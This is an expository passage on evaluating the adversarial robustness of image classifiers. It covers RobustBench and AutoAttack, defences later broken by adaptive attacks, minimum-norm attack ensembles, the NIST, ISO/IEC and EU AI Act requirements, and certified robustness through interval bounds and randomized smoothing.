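Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around AutoAttack. They run the test themselves, independently of a model's designers, and publish the result next to the lowest accuracy that any other attack has achieved. A submission needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, which the designers may share privately. The model also has to meet three conditions:

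- Its gradients must not generally be zero, because a rounding step like the one in the three-number example disables most of AutoAttack.
- It must give the same output every time, because randomness makes gradients noisy and changes what robust accuracy means.
- It must not run an optimisation loop on each input, because differentiating through the loop is very difficult or expensive.

Croce and colleagues say that defences which break these rules and have no proof of robustness often make attacks harder without making the model more robust. They admit that the rules may bias the leaderboard and intend to relax them if a reliable standard test for such defences appears. The rules exclude diffusion purifiers and most other test-time defences, so the absence of these defences from the leaderboard is not evidence that they are weak.

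The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench is still the one trained with 300 million synthetic images, which has 73.71% robust accuracy. At the same perturbation budget, the best CIFAR-100 network listed has 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% clean accuracy.

Testing defenses with the same attacks makes figures from different papers comparable. The Feature Scatter paper reported 60.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the TRADES paper reported 56.4%. AutoAttack reversed that ranking, reducing Feature Scatter to 36.6% and TRADES to 53.1%.

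The cost is that everyone knows the test in advance. A designer who tries twenty additions to a network and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score may be selecting the one that best confuses AutoAttack, without intending to. The leaderboard has several examples of additions to an existing robust network that did well until someone attacked them differently:

| Addition | Dataset | AutoAttack | Lowest known | Network without the addition |
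|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| SODEF | CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

*MeanSparse* (2024) presented the 72.08% as a new robustness record. In each row, the addition seemed to raise accuracy by one to five points but actually weakened the network. The attack on MeanSparse used Auto-PGD with BPDA, and the attack on SODEF used adversarial examples transferred from the network without the addition. Both techniques were years old when these defences appeared.

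Croce and colleagues foresaw the problem and invited outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks. They also added an automatic warning that appears when Square Attack lowers a model's accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. They added it because of k-Winners-Take-All, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Square Attack was run from 30 random starts instead of one.

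For seven of the ten top CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench, the robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack is also the lowest known. Either AutoAttack's estimate is close to the true robust accuracy of these models, or nobody has reported a better attack. A close estimate is plausible for networks whose only defence is adversarial training, because many groups have attacked such networks for years. It is much less plausible for a network with a new component, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that such a network is more robust until someone has attacked the component itself.

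Attacks can also be fitted to the models they are tested on. Researchers used to try new attacks mainly on the networks from Mądry and colleagues and from TRADES, and the best two attacks on the Mądry networks differed by only 0.03 points. An improvement that small may not carry over to other models. Researchers can check whether it does by using RobustBench's public collection of trained networks.

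### Minimum-norm attack ensembles

AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, and rankings can change with the budget. Scionis and colleagues (2026) use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change to each image that makes the model fail. A single run gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget. If the smallest ℓ∞ changes found for four images are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, estimated robust accuracy is 50% at 8/255 (about 0.031) and 25% at 0.05.

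The evaluator runs several such attacks and keeps the smallest change that any of them finds for each image, which extends the per-example rule to distances. Running every attack at full length would take a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues start with an empty set and repeatedly add whichever attack, or extra run of an attack, improves the result most per query, until they reach a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. A query is one forward or backward pass through the model. Stating the limit matters because comparisons between attacks often ignore how much computation each one uses. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that such comparisons are unreliable partly because of inconsistent computing budgets and public attack code that nobody has checked against the original.

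The attack sets were chosen using 17 models and tested on 13 others. Both the sets and AutoAttack were judged by how close they came to the best result from the whole pool of attacks over all budgets. With 12,000 queries, the set matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models under ℓ1, on 12 under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞. Under ℓ2, the 4,000-query set already matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 models, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries at its standard budget.

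The margins under ℓ∞ are small. On a scale where 100 matches the pool, the new sets scored between 99.1 and 99.9 and AutoAttack between 98.3 and 99.7. The scale also favours the new sets, since they consist of attacks from the pool that defines it. Every attack in that pool uses gradients, so the new sets include no gradient-free attack. On k-Winners-Take-All, Square Attack, the only gradient-free attack in AutoAttack, lowered accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient attacks had finished. An evaluator who wants the full curve could use the new sets and add Square Attack.

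Scionis and colleagues also propose a way to rank models without choosing a budget. They divide the area under each model's accuracy curve by the area for a hypothetical model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. The index is a useful summary, but two models whose curves cross can get the same score, so a defender who cares about robustness at 8/255 still has to check the curve at that budget.

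### What official documents require

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It classifies attacks and defences and defines terms for them, to give later standards and practice guides a common language. In a 2025 presentation on the subject, Vassilev divides attackers into white-box, grey-box and black-box types. NIST calls AI 100-2 voluntary guidance, so it doesn't require anyone to run white-box or other tests.

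ISO/IEC 24029 is a series from two international standards bodies on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a technical report that surveys existing statistical and formal methods but doesn't impose requirements. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) sets out how to choose, apply and manage formal methods, which try to prove a property of the network and produce a proof, a counterexample or no answer. Part 3, on statistical methods, was a draft under review by national members when ISO/IEC last listed it. The draft presents these methods as a way to explore a network's inputs more widely than proofs can.

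Wide exploration is useful for estimating how a network copes with ordinary variation such as bad lighting, but it is a poor guide to how the network copes with an attacker, because random sampling easily misses rare adversarial examples. The formal methods in Part 2 are more relevant to attacks. A proof that covers every change within a budget also covers the changes that an adaptive attacker would find, so it would make an adaptive test unnecessary for that budget. But Part 2 does not require evaluators to design an attack for the defence when a formal method gives no answer.

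Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their providers must take measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. The article doesn't specify which attacks to test, the attacker's budget or how much the evaluator must know about the system. Article 55 requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models but doesn't require the tests to be adaptive or white-box.

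The Act leaves technical detail to supporting standards, which the European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write. Once the Commission has officially listed a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. How strict Article 15 is in practice therefore depends largely on the tests in those standards. CEN and CENELEC have already adopted Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029, but it is a survey of methods and doesn't set how much effort an evaluator must make.

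None of these documents requires an adaptive white-box test. A provider could satisfy the wording of Article 15 with evidence that Carlini and colleagues would reject, such as a test showing that an old attack fails against its system, if the authorities accepted that evidence as appropriate.

### Proof instead of attack

A certificate is a proof that no change within a budget alters the model's answer for a given input. An evaluator can get one by tracking the range of values that each part of the network can take. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, the three inputs of the classifier with weights (2, −1, 1) can range from 0.25 to 0.75, from −0.05 to 0.45, and from 0.05 to 0.55. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.25 − 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.1, which is above zero, so the label can't change.

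In a deep network, the ranges grow too wide as they pass from layer to layer. Suppose two units both copy the first input and a later unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks only the two ranges gives a range of −0.5 to 0.5. After many layers, the method may be unable to prove that a robust network is robust. More exact methods track how units depend on each other but become too slow for large networks.

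Designers can train a network to keep these ranges narrow. Croce and Hein tested a digit classifier trained in this way, with a budget of 0.3. Its certified accuracy was 93.32% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy on the test set lies between the two. On CIFAR-10, this kind of training reduces clean accuracy much more, and the verified network on RobustBench from the first section reaches only 44.73%.

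Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. The defender adds random noise from a bell curve to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Let σ be the spread of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets that label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer can't change under any ℓ2 change smaller than R, which in simplified form is

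R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is about 0.64. Other values of p give these radii at the same σ:

| p | R |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 |

The formula comes from finding the most fragile classifier consistent with p, which has a flat boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the right side of a flat boundary, the original input must be 1.28 standard deviations of the noise away from it, or 0.64. An attacker who moves the input that far puts it on the boundary, where half of the copies get the label. Any other classifier with the same p tolerates a shift at least that large, so the certificate is valid regardless of the network's internal structure.

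The defender has to estimate p from samples. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is above about 0.87, which reduces R to about 0.56. The certificate therefore has a small, stated chance of being wrong.

A certificate guarantees that no attacker can change the label by perturbing the input within a given radius, even if the attacker knows the whole system and adapts to it. Gradient masking and weak attacks can't inflate that radius. But the certificate doesn't guarantee that the original label was correct. Carlini and colleagues also point out that proofs about a test set cover only the inputs in that set. A smoothed classifier can compute a certificate for each new input, but nobody can promise in advance that the radius will be large.

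The certificate also depends on the threat model. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move a CIFAR-10 image by up to 1.74 in ℓ2 distance, far beyond the certified radius of 0.64. The certificate covers ℓ∞ changes only up to just under 3/255. To cover 8/255 with the same noise, p would have to exceed 99.97%.

More noise gives larger radii for the same p but makes pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images as correctly labelled at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, while the same smoothed classifier labelled 67% correctly without an attack. Each certificate also took 100,000 runs of the network, which is too slow for many uses.

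Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Suppose an implementation of the three-number classifier adds 1,000,000 to the score and then subtracts it, which changes nothing in exact arithmetic. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.27, the lowest possible score is 1.1 − 4 × 0.27 = 0.02, so a proof shows that the label stays positive. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, numbers near a million are spaced 0.0625 apart, so 1,000,000.02 rounds to 1,000,000 and the final score is 0. The classifier then returns the negative label, which the proof ruled out. The unaltered input scores 1.125 and keeps its positive label, so testing on it would not reveal the problem.

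Floating-point rounding can also produce false certificates in randomized smoothing. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, Voráček and Hein (2022) constructed a classifier for which the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26, although an adversarial example exists at a distance of 0.8. They also produced false certificates for CIFAR-10 images. These classifiers were built to exploit rounding, so the result doesn't show that published certificates are generally wrong. They also give a corrected procedure that takes almost no extra time, so evaluators have little reason to use the standard one.

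The table compares what an evaluator can expect from each standard:

| Standard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 checklist | Errors known by 2019, such as a vague threat model or too few attack steps | New kinds of error, and a poor adaptive attack by someone who follows every item |
| Per-example scoring | Every input that at least one of the attacks breaks | Inputs that only an untried attack would break |
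| AutoAttack | Badly chosen step sizes, vanishing cross-entropy gradients and some other masking | Weaknesses that appear only when an attack targets a particular component |
| RobustBench | Inflated published figures for fixed, deterministic networks | Randomised and test-time defences, and overfitting to AutoAttack until someone submits a better attack |
| Minimum-norm ensembles | Weaknesses and changes of rank away from the usual budget | Weaknesses that gradients don't reveal |
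| NIST AI 100-2 | Inconsistent terms | Weak tests, since it requires none |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Part 2: any violation of the chosen property, if the method reaches an answer | Networks too large to verify, and changes outside the chosen property |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems who ignore adversarial examples | Weak tests, unless the supporting standards rule them out |
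| Certificates | Every attack within the certified distance, known or unknown | Larger or different changes, labels that were already wrong, and rounding errors |
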